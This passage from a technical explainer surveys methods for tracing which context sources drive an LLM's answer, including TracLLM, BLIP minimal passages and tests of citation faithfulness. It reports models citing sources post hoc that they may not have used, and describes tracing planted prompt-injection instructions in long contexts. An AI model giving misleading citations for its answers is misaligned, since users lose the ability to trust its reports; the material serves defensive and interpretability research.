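Access to probabilities is a bigger obstacle, because CAMAB has to know how probable the old answer is in a new context. A provider that returns log-probabilities may return them only for the tokens in the new answer and a few alternatives to them. If the new answer begins differently from the old one, the layer may not get the probabilities it needs. Several leading models return no log-probabilities. Pan and colleagues say that a version of CAMAB that needs only text is an open direction for research.

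### Searching a long context

Wang and colleagues' own method, TracLLM, reduces the number of calls by discarding large parts of the context early. Suppose the layer has to find the five most influential of 200 passages. TracLLM divides the passages into a few groups and scores each group as if it were a single source. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. On stories averaging about 18,000 words, TracLLM took about 11 minutes per answer, while computing Shapley values with twenty orders took over an hour. TracLLM was also slightly more accurate, as 96% of the passages it named contained planted text, compared with 93% for Shapley values.

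For providers that return no probabilities, Wang and colleagues replace the log-probability with BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share, so TracLLM needs only the text the model returns. With GPT-4o mini, it found 90% of the planted passages when there were three planted instructions. It also found more than 90% in both attacks that depended on a pair of texts, where testing each passage on its own had mostly failed.

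BLEU would work less well for the contract, because the wrong answer "The contract ends on 31 December 2027" shares all but one of its words with the right answer and would still get a high score. Wang and colleagues tested only ten wrong answers that differed from the right ones by a single word, and they used an open model whose probabilities they could read. For the contract, the layer should extract the date from each answer and compare the dates.

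Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM, combined with exact Shapley values, finds all the responsible passages in two cases, provided it keeps at least as many groups as there are such passages. In the first case, the answer appears only when all the responsible passages are present, and in the second, it appears whenever at least one is. The contract fits neither case, because the email is enough to produce the answer alone, while A and B produce it only together.

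The search could lose B. Suppose the first division puts A and C in one group and B in another. The group with A and C produces the date by itself, and B's group never adds anything, so B's group scores 0. TracLLM may then discard that group before scoring B individually.

TracLLM's final scores are also harder to interpret than Shapley values. When it averages a source's contributions over random orders, it keeps only the largest fifth, since many orders reveal little about the source. In the contract example, keeping only each source's largest contribution across the six orders would give A, B and C a score of 1 each. TracLLM then takes the highest of several methods' scores for each passage. The result no longer measures any of the quantities in the table of methods, but it is useful for investigating an attack, where it is important not to miss a planted passage. On long stories with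 three planted instructions, deleting the five passages TracLLM found cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 2%.

### What really runs on text alone

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and linear fits can all work from the model's text output alone if *v* depends only on the answers. If the answers vary at random, *v*(*S*) becomes the share of tries that give the original date, and every method needs several times as many model calls.

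In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) call the target model only to collect training data, so scoring an answer later takes no further calls. They collect 20,000 responses from the target model and train a small network, a surrogate, to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. The surrogate gives each pair a number called its energy, which is low if the two texts seem to belong together. A second network learns from these energies to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. For comparison, they built a version of LIME that uses only text and makes up to 1,000 calls per prompt. At that maximum, LIME makes as many calls for 20 prompts as the surrogate method makes in total.

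They tested both methods on biographies that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote from lists of facts. For each method, they prompted the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. An entailment model then scored how well each new text supported the original sentence. A good selection should give a high score with the selected facts and a low one without them. For Llama, the surrogate scored 0.62 with the selected facts and 0.51 without them, a gap of 0.11. The gap was 0.13 for the LIME version and −0.24 for a random selection.

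A much simpler method, which looks for facts whose wording resembles the output sentence, had a gap of 0.06. When Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity of meaning instead, the simple method's gap was 0.24 and the surrogate's was 0.02. When they used log-probabilities, the simple method's gap was 0.73 and the surrogate's was 0.12. Biographies built from short facts favour matching by wording, but a layer's developers should still try it before they collect 20,000 responses.

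Unlike the methods that remove sources, the surrogate does not test how the documents behind a particular answer affect the target model. Rezaee and colleagues call their approach observational, not causal. In the contract example, the surrogate would probably pick the email, whose wording is closest to the answer, even if the model had calculated the date. When the company replaces the model, it has to collect new responses and retrain the surrogate.

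*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also scores a stand-in for the model, but one simple enough that its Shapley values can be calculated exactly. For every token in the context, the method stores a list of numbers that represents the text just before it. To explain one token of the answer, such as "2028", it finds the context tokens whose preceding text is represented most similarly to the text before "2028". Those tokens vote on what should come next, and a context token gets credit if adding it changes the result of the vote to "2028". The paper reports accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing individual words and figures.

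By this rule, only a token identical to the answer token can get a positive score. If "2028" is a single token, neither A nor B can get a positive score for it, because neither contains it. The method can find where a figure appears in the sources, but it can't recognise that a figure was calculated from them. It also needs internal representations, which text APIs don't return. A layer could compute them with a separate open model, but the explanation would then not involve the model that wrote the answer.

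### Estimating every leave-one-out score together

In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed that the number of evaluations needed for leave-one-out scores doesn't have to grow with the length of the context. Ordinarily, a context with *n* tokens takes *n* evaluations, one for each deletion. Their algorithm estimates all *n* results to within an error proportional to ε, with a probability of 99%, using

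O(√log(1/ε) / ε)

evaluations. The O means "at most a constant times this". For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, whether the context has 20,000 tokens or 200,000. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them. Each token *i* has a dial *w*ᵢ that runs from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where the rest of the model can no longer attend to it. Let φ(*w*) be the log-probability of the original answer at a given setting of all the dials. Around the setting where every token is present, φ has a Taylor expansion:

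φ(*w*) = φ(0) + terms in single dials + terms in products of two dials + terms in products of three dials + …

A single backward pass through the network gives the terms that involve only one dial, for every token. There are too many higher terms to compute one by one, with about *n*² products of two dials and *n*³ of three. Instead, the algorithm turns all the dials together in a random direction and computes how the gradient changes. Suitable averages over many random directions, called sketches, estimate the higher terms that matter for deleting each token.

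These estimates are too noisy for some tokens. But the total noise over all tokens has a limit, so only about 1/ε tokens can have very noisy estimates. The algorithm identifies those tokens and deletes each one separately to get its exact score.

All of this depends on an assumption called stability. If *T*⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of coefficients of degree *r* in the expansion, stability requires that for every positive number *B*,

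‖*T*⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(*B*) / *B*ʳ,

where ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of the coefficients and α(*B*) doesn't grow with the length of the context. In other words, the higher terms have to shrink very quickly. The evidence that real models satisfy this is still thin. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 passages on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They scored the passage that contained the answer exactly and sketched the rest, and the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four degrees they measured. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

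A layer that exchanges only text with a provider can't use this algorithm, which needs gradients and control over the model's attention. It suits organisations that run their own models, and a provider could in principle offer it as a service. But it only speeds up the calculation of leave-one-out scores, and for the contract even exact scores would all be zero.

### When scores are no better than guessing

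*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on attribution scores, which people often use to predict how changing a model's input would change its output. For a large class of attribution methods, these predictions can be no more reliable than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. A method is linear if an input's score depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects of each input. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual input. Leave-one-out scores aren't complete, as the contract's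 three zeros show, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Suppose a lender's model has one input, the applicant's credit score. It gives an applicant with a score of 700 a 60% chance of approval, and its average over the baseline applicants is also 60%. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's prediction minus that average, which is 0. This doesn't tell the applicant whether a slightly higher score would help, because the attribution is 0 whether the model's curve rises or falls around 700, as long as the average stays at 60%.

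This is the core of the proof. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are two models that behave in those ways and receive the same attribution. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between "rising" and "falling". Since it is the same for both models, they must answer "falling" with the same probability *p* in both cases. They are right about the falling model with probability *p*, and right about the rising one with probability 1 − *p*. Taking the worst case over all models with each behaviour gives the theorem:

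sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss already gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but the theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear.

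Since the theorem concerns the worst case, a method might still do well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were also close to guessing on images.

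The result doesn't carry over directly to deleting documents. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous inputs and say the same argument would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A document is either present or absent, so there are no other values at which to adjust the behaviour.

A similar problem arises with three documents. Suppose a more cautious model gives the date only if it has the email and at least one of contract documents A and B. The email completes the answer in four of the six orders, and A and B each complete it in one, so the Shapley values are again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The linear fit also gives the same weights, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. But deleting the email changes the cautious model's answer and not the original model's, so someone who has only these scores can't tell whether deleting it will change the answer.

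### Testing the change that matters

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. In their example, the question is whether the output reacts when an input moves within a range of width δ. They evaluate the model at *n* random points in that range and report a reaction if the output exceeds ε at any of them. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real reaction with a probability of at least

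1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five evaluations detect a reaction to a single input at least 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% for ten inputs requires about 20,000 evaluations.

Questions about documents often take much less computation, because the person asking has one particular change in mind. A compliance officer who wants to know whether the answer would have been different without a forbidden document needs only the leave-one-out test for that document.

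A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting a source, so an engineer who plans to correct the email needs a different test. The layer can put the corrected email, say with the date 30 November 2028, into the context and send the request again. If the model now answers 30 November, the correction will change tomorrow's answer, even though the email's leave-one-out score was 0. If the model still answers 31 December, the other two documents outweigh the email, and correcting it alone won't be enough.

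## Finding the smallest passage that reproduces the answer

An attribution score reduces a table of experiments to one number per source. A layer can instead show the reader a small part of the context that is enough for the model to give the same answer. BLIP, a program Lin and colleagues introduced in their paper on provenance for data processing, finds such a part using only requests to the model, so it can be used with any model an organisation can call.

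Lin and colleagues work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from over 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When a model extracts the officers' names from a 35-page file, the journalists often read the whole file to check. BLIP is designed to reduce the file to the few sentences that are enough for the model to produce the answer.

### Reproducing passages and minimal passages

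Let *T* be the text in the context, divided into sentences, and let *A* be the model's answer to a question about *T*. A selection *P* of sentences from *T*, in their original order, is a *reproducing passage* if the same model, given only the question and *P*, gives an answer equivalent to *A*. Lin and colleagues call this "verifiable provenance". The full text qualifies, but a shorter passage takes less time to read.

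A reproducing passage is *minimal* if deleting any one of its sentences changes the answer. It is *strictly minimal* if no smaller selection of its sentences reproduces the answer. The second condition is harder to meet because deleting several sentences together must also change the answer.

For the contract question, each source can be treated as one sentence. If the model gives the date whenever it has the email C, and also whenever it has both A and B, then C alone and A with B are the two strictly minimal passages, even though C is shorter. They match the why-provenance of the database query, {{*c*}, {*a*, *b*}}. A database can record those sets while it runs the query, but the explanation layer has to find them by trying different passages on the language model.

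### How BLIP shortens a text

A text of *n* sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, far too many to test. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text is possible, but on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP therefore makes a rough cut first (pruning), then deletes single sentences (refinement).

To prune a text, BLIP divides it into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and the answer together. It can rank them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, or by having a language model score each block from 1 to 10. To find how many of the top blocks it needs, BLIP can try the best one, then the best two, and so on until they reproduce the answer. Or it can start with about the top half and then try fewer or more depending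 on the result. Before each request, it puts the selected blocks back in their original order.

Adding blocks one at a time sends little text when a few blocks are enough. If the answer needs the top *k* blocks, BLIP sends 1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2 blocks in total, which is 6 for *k* = 3 but 120 for *k* = 15. Halving sends between 19 and 67 blocks. The recommended version adds blocks until it has tried about eight, then switches to halving. The published pseudocode for halving mistakenly returns the last selection it tried, even if that selection failed. An implementation should instead return the last selection that worked, or the full text if none did.

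During refinement, BLIP goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one if the rest still gives the answer. It repeats this until a complete pass deletes nothing. The passage is then minimal, because removing any single sentence would lose the answer. For longer passages, BLIP tries to delete one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one after a failure. It starts at the end to save money, because successive requests then begin with the same text, and repeated openings cost half as much with GPT-4o mini and a quarter as much with Gemini 2 Flash.

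Long before language models, programmers used this idea, called delta debugging, to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits Zeller and Hildebrandt with the original minimising algorithm and uses it to shorten prompts for models that return only text.

### Cost and accuracy on seven datasets

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five sets of questions about documents, with 500 questions in each, and two sets about tables. These are the results for the recommended version on the documents, with GPT-4o mini:

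| Dataset | Average document, in tokens | Passage size, as a share of the document | Cost, relative to answering the question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 times | 8.0 seconds |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 times | 8.3 seconds |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, several facts) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 times | 4.0 seconds |
| CUAD (contracts) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 9.8 seconds |
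| PubMedQA (medical research) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 times | 4.2 seconds |

The times leave out the calculation of the embeddings. Results on the first three datasets were similar with Gemini 2 Flash.

If a ratio of 1.3 also held for GPT-6.1 Sol, reducing a context of 20,000 tokens would cost about 5 cents, compared with about $2 for leave-one-out scores on 50 passages. The real cost would probably be higher, because the models in the test answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model writes out its reasoning again for every deletion BLIP tries.

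Asking the model which sentences it used takes less computation. Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences, showed the model the question and its answer, and prompted it to list the sentences that had contributed. On average over the five datasets, the listed sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question worked less well for the amount of text selected. The most similar 10% of each document reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the most similar 1% did so in 9% to 23%.

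BLIP scored 100% by design, because it returns a passage only after checking that the passage reproduces the answer. A layer could apply the same check to the model's own list and start BLIP's search only if the list fails. For GPT-4o, this would avoid about three-quarters of the searches.

A list that fails the check isn't necessarily a false report of what the model used. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the answer came from a sentence that began "we employed 29,239 people". BLIP also kept an earlier mention of Amazon, because the model needed it to link "we" to the company. A list with only the sentence about employees would fail the check, even if the model took the number from that sentence.

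The table questions are a harder test because the correct rows are known. The test used 100 questions about each of two databases, on films and restaurants, with about 64,000 tokens of context. BLIP's passages always included all the correct rows, and 96% to 100% of them contained no others. The lists that models wrote themselves were exactly right for 58% to 83% of the questions. However, each question came with only one set of correct rows. If a second set had often been enough to produce the answer, BLIP would sometimes have returned that set and missed the first. BLIP never missed a correct row, which suggests that the test contained few cases like the contract, where the model can reach the answer in two ways.

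### Why a sufficient passage doesn't prove reliance

Suppose the layer applies refinement to the contract question, starting with all three sources in the order A, B, C:

| Sources sent | Model's answer | What BLIP does |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 31 December 2028 | Deletes C |
| A | 31 December 2027 | Keeps B |
| B | No date | Keeps A |

A second pass deletes nothing, so BLIP returns A and B. This would happen even if the model had originally copied the date from the email and ignored the other two sources. The result is correct by BLIP's definition, since A and B together are sufficient for the answer and neither is sufficient alone. But the manager would see two documents that the model may not have used to produce the answer.

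If refinement started with A instead, it would delete A, then B, and return the email. Pruning can also change the result. If the three sources fell into different blocks, the email would probably rank first because its wording is closest to the answer. BLIP would test the email alone, get the right date and stop, even if the model had calculated the date from A and B. The passage shown therefore depends on the order of the documents, their wording and the search strategy, and it could be the same however the model reached its answer.

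Knowledge from training widens the gap. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this by taking answers that contained a number or date from the retrieved passages, replacing that value with a false one throughout the passages, and asking the question again. They classed the original claim as coming from the context if the model then gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the true one.

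They also asked each question with no passages at all. The six small open models they tested still produced the value for 33% to 84% of the claims from memory and 10% to 60% of those from the context. In these cases, BLIP could delete every sentence and return an empty passage, because the question alone reproduces the value. A reader would naturally take an empty passage to mean that the model hadn't used the documents.

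That conclusion would be wrong for many of the claims. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, could produce the correct value without any passages for 220 claims, but for 191 of those it gave the false value once the passages contained it. Instructing the model to answer only from the documents might prevent some of the empty passages, because it might then decline to answer when it has no documents.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether scores based on deletion could separate the two kinds of claim. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite did no better than chance. They attribute this to the fact that deleting a passage removes its support for every possible value, and the model can fall back on another source or on memory. A false value puts the passage in conflict with the model's memory, so the model has to follow one or the other. The replacement test isn't conclusive either, since a model might have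 used a passage originally and still not repeat an obviously wrong date. When the researchers changed dates by more than a century, they classed a larger share of claims as coming from memory than when they changed them by a few years.

### What the guarantee assumes

BLIP guarantees that the model gave an equivalent answer from the passage and a different answer each time BLIP deleted one of the passage's sentences. The reader has to trust that BLIP's equivalence check was correct and that the model would respond the same way again.

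Ordinary code can compare dates, postcodes or yes-or-no answers. For longer answers, BLIP has a language model judge whether two texts mean the same. Lin and colleagues tested five models as judges, each with four prompts, on 2,000 labelled pairs of texts. The judges were right 90% to 97% of the time, and about 94% on average. But a search makes many comparisons. If it needed 20, each with an independent 6% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 71%. The real figure is probably lower, because many comparisons are easier than those in the test.

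If the judge wrongly labels two answers as different, BLIP keeps a sentence it could have deleted, and the reader has slightly more to read. The opposite error is worse, because BLIP then deletes a sentence the answer depends on, and the final passage may not reproduce the answer. BLIP's 100% success rate wouldn't reveal this error, because the rate relies on the same kind of judgment.

Lin and colleagues tested how repeatable the answers were with three models and 500 requests from each of three datasets, sending each request 50 times at temperature zero. On average, the most common answer made up 93% to 99% of the 50 when compared by exact wording, and 97% to 99.8% when a model compared the meaning. A single atypical answer could still lead BLIP to keep or delete the wrong sentence, but this should be rare.

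Several newer models no longer accept a temperature of zero, so a layer that uses them can't assume the same stability. The layer could send every trial five times and count a passage as reproducing the answer if at least four of the answers match, but the search would then take five times as many requests. Lin and colleagues also treat two outputs as equally likely if their probabilities differ by less than 0.01. This requires probabilities that many providers don't return, but it affected fewer than 1% of cases, so a layer can probably do without it.

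### Minimal passages with a shorter one inside

BLIP's final pass removes only one sentence at a time, so a minimal passage may contain a much shorter one that also reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues' first theorem is meant to rule this out for *weakly monotonic* tasks. In such a task, any passage that reproduces the answer can be expanded to the full text by adding one sentence at a time, in some order, without ever losing the answer. According to the theorem, every minimal passage in such a task is also strictly minimal.

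This does not follow from the definition. Take a text with four sentences, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and suppose that only these selections reproduce the answer:

{*a*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}.

This could happen if *a* states the answer, *b* and *c* each mislead the model unless the other is present, and *d* corrects the effect of *b* but not of *c*. The task is weakly monotonic because one can reach the full text from {*a*} by adding *d*, then *b*, then *c*, and from {*a*, *b*, *c*} by adding *d*. But {*a*, *b*, *c*} is minimal, since {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} all fail, even though it contains the smaller passage {*a*}, which succeeds. Refinement of the full text would return {*a*, *b*, *c*} because it deletes *d* and then can't delete *c*, *b* or *a*.

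The proof assumes that the path from {*a*} to the full text goes through {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The definition guarantees only that some path reaches the full text, and here that path goes through {*a*, *b*, *d*}.

The conclusion does hold for *strongly monotonic* tasks, where adding sentences to a reproducing passage never loses the answer. Suppose a minimal passage *P* contained a smaller reproducing passage. Deleting a sentence of *P* that is not in the smaller passage would leave a passage that still contains the smaller one. That passage would still reproduce the answer, so *P* would not be minimal.

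Lin and colleagues report that about 90% of tasks are strongly monotonic. For each question, they took one minimal passage, made 100 larger passages by adding other sentences at random, and counted how many reproduced the answer. The 90% is the average of those counts, not the share of tasks that are strongly monotonic. If 90 of the 100 larger passages reproduced the answer for every question, the average would be 90% even though no task was strongly monotonic. They also tested one minimal passage per question to get their figure of over 95% for weakly monotonic tasks, but the definition applies to every passage that reproduces the answer.

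The flaw in the theorem does limited harm in practice. The passage still reproduces the answer but may include unnecessary sentences, so an explanation layer shouldn't label it "the smallest evidence for this answer".

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) avoids the problem by defining sufficiency through rules instead of a model's behaviour. Its system, Certify, works out which facts a question requires and how they combine. For the contract, one rule could be that the start date, the term and the extension together give the end date, and another that a stated end date is enough. A set of passages is sufficient if an answer follows from its facts under these rules. An extra passage can only add facts, so sufficiency is strongly monotonic, and deleting passages one at a time gives a strictly minimal set.

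A language model still has to break the question into requirements and decide which passage states which fact, so the guarantee holds only if it does both correctly. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the passages state, not which of them the answering model relied on. In Zhang and Sun's tests, answers from the reduced sets were correct 80% of the time, compared with 57% for answers from everything the search had retrieved. This suggests that extra passages often lead a model to a wrong answer, which strong monotonicity rules out.

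### When the reader needs more than the model

For some questions, even a correct minimal passage is useless. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5, where the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce the answer, 3. If the question is which officers a file mentions at most three times, one mention of each officer may be enough to reproduce the list, but it doesn't show that the file never mentions any of them a fourth time. Questions about something absent have the same problem. If the manager asks whether anyone has given notice to end the contract and the model answers "no", it may give the same answer when given an empty page.

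Lin and colleagues recommend BLIP for questions that involve looking up, filtering or combining facts, and for simple counts and sums of positive numbers. They exclude ambiguous questions, such as one about Amazon's revenue that doesn't specify a month, quarter or year. They also exclude wrong answers, reasoning that no passage could lead a person to the same wrong answer.

That last argument is too optimistic. Suppose the model overlooks the amendment and the email and answers that the contract ends on 31 December 2027. Source A alone reproduces this answer, so BLIP can return A. A manager who reads only A will calculate the same date and conclude that the answer is right, because BLIP has removed the two documents that contradict it.

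Qualifications can disappear for the same reason. Suppose a separate sentence in the amendment says that it has no effect until both parties sign. If that sentence doesn't affect the model's answer, BLIP will remove it, even though the manager needs that warning. The layer can reduce this risk by showing the passage within the original document, with the surrounding text visible.

Models also answer questions when the passages don't provide enough evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports that existing methods answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. It argues that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on the model. A model may reproduce an answer from a passage that would not convince a careful reader.

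In an example from Lin and colleagues, someone asks when a scientific paper appeared, and the passage that reproduces the year comes from the paper's reference list, where it is the date of a different work. The model gives the same answer from this passage as from the title page, so a person has to reject it. BLIP can then look for other passages by splitting the text into halves, testing each half and continuing with those that reproduce the answer. Asking for up to five passages instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 times the cost of answering the question to about 1.8 times.

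This search is not guaranteed to find every minimal passage. If the sources are in the order A, B, C, it can split them into A and B on one side and C on the other, and it finds that A and B together give the date, as does C alone. If the order is A, C, B, the same split puts A and C on one side and B on the other. The search then finds C but never tests A and B together without it.

In one study, eight participants judged answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. They said that 82% of BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information, compared with 21% of the others. The study didn't report whether the passages helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

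Some participants still needed more text than the model did. One passage named a reporting officer under a heading about the use of force, which was enough for the model to list him as having used force. The participants couldn't tell whether he had used force or only written the report.

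## Citations and reasons written by the model itself

BLIP sends extra requests to find a passage that is enough for the answer. Prompting the model to cite its sources as it writes, or to give its reasons afterwards, takes fewer requests. But the model generates citations and reasons like any other text, so a plausible reason may not be the real one. Researchers call it post-rationalization when a model attaches a citation or reason that fits an answer it reached in another way. For example, the model might calculate the contract's end date from A and B and then cite the email.

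### Planting words to see whether a citation moves

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. An outsider can't observe the causal effect, so they looked for a testable consequence. If the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context shouldn't change a faithful citation.

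The researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalization. This happened in 57% of cases when the model had judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it, 55% when it had cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was chosen at random.

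In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They required the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a retrieved passage that the sentence hadn't cited. In one case, the model had written that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in the context.

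To measure what the planted words did, one needs to know how often the model would cite the same passage without them. In the main version of the test, this rate is zero by construction. Taking the four words out restores the original context, and the researchers had chosen the passage because the original sentence didn't cite it. They also tried a version in which they first swapped in a passage from a different question. That needed new runs, and without planted words the model and three variants of it cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The results for Qwen, after subtracting the control, were:

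| Dataset | Sentences tested | Citation moved to a relevant passage | Citation moved to an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, is closer to one in eleven. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study can't show which difference lowered the rate.

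The control made the biggest difference when the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rates were 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them. The rate without them was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% also came from documents of this kind, but they counted only citations for the planted phrase, so citations for other sentences don't explain their result.

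The missing control doesn't explain the 57% either, since the control for that version is zero. Some of the gap between 57% and 14% may come from leaving out the 30% to 37% of answers in which the planted phrase didn't appear again. If those answers were included and none of their citations had moved, the rate would still be 36% to 40%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the different models and formats. Command R+ writes its answer first without citations and then again with them, which may encourage it to pick the citations afterwards.

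Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. None did detectably better than Qwen. One agent, R-Search, followed the planted words about 3 percentage points more often on RAGTruth, and every other difference was small enough to be chance. The study couldn't reliably detect differences below about seven points, so a small improvement is possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for more, and one agent declined to answer 52% of the questions in one dataset. The lack of improvement isn't very surprising, since the training reward didn't depend on citations.

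### What a moved citation shows

Suppose the model cites the email for the contract's end date, and the citation moves to the amendment when the layer copies "ends on 31 December" there. The citation would move this way if the model produced the date first and then chose a citation by matching words. The model could have copied the date from the email, which would make its original citation right about the source, or calculated the date from A and B, which would make that citation wrong.

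The test therefore shows that the choice of citation is sensitive to surface wording. This is a good reason to distrust the citation, but the model may still have used the source it first cited. Khan and Bhuyan call the moved citations unfaithful in their summary, but they acknowledge another reading among the study's limitations. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so the model may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. They didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this reading applies.

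A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful. If a model took the name of the Joker's actor from its training, and then picked the passage whose meaning fits best, it would cite the article about Ledger with or without the planted words. So the share of citations that move could be higher or lower than the share that are unfaithful.

The experiment also has two smaller problems. Khan and Bhuyan always added the words at the end of a passage, so some of the effect may come from their position. They also compared adding four words with adding nothing, rather than with adding four other words, so they can't rule out that any small disturbance would move some citations. But the 17 cases in 7,625 suggest that a disturbance alone rarely attracts a citation to the altered passage, at least when that passage is irrelevant.

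Changing the cited information tests more directly whether the model relied on it. Wallat and colleagues note, though they didn't test this, that a model that cites faithfully should change its answer or turn to other evidence if the relevant information in the cited document changes. The layer can check this by changing the date in the email and sending the request again, much as Abbas and colleagues did with false values. If the model still answers 31 December and still cites the email, the new citation is wrong, and the original one becomes doubtful.

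### Predicting other answers from an explanation

A self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model writes for its own answer, is harder to test than a citation because it may not point to any document. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether self-explanations help a reader predict the model's answers in other cases. For example, if a model attributes its diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

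The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about a profile, such as a patient's, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar profile from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer for the new profile.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
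5. The first model answers for the new profile, and the researchers score both guesses.

The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it,

gain = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative gain means that they made the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a gain of about 0.35, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes.

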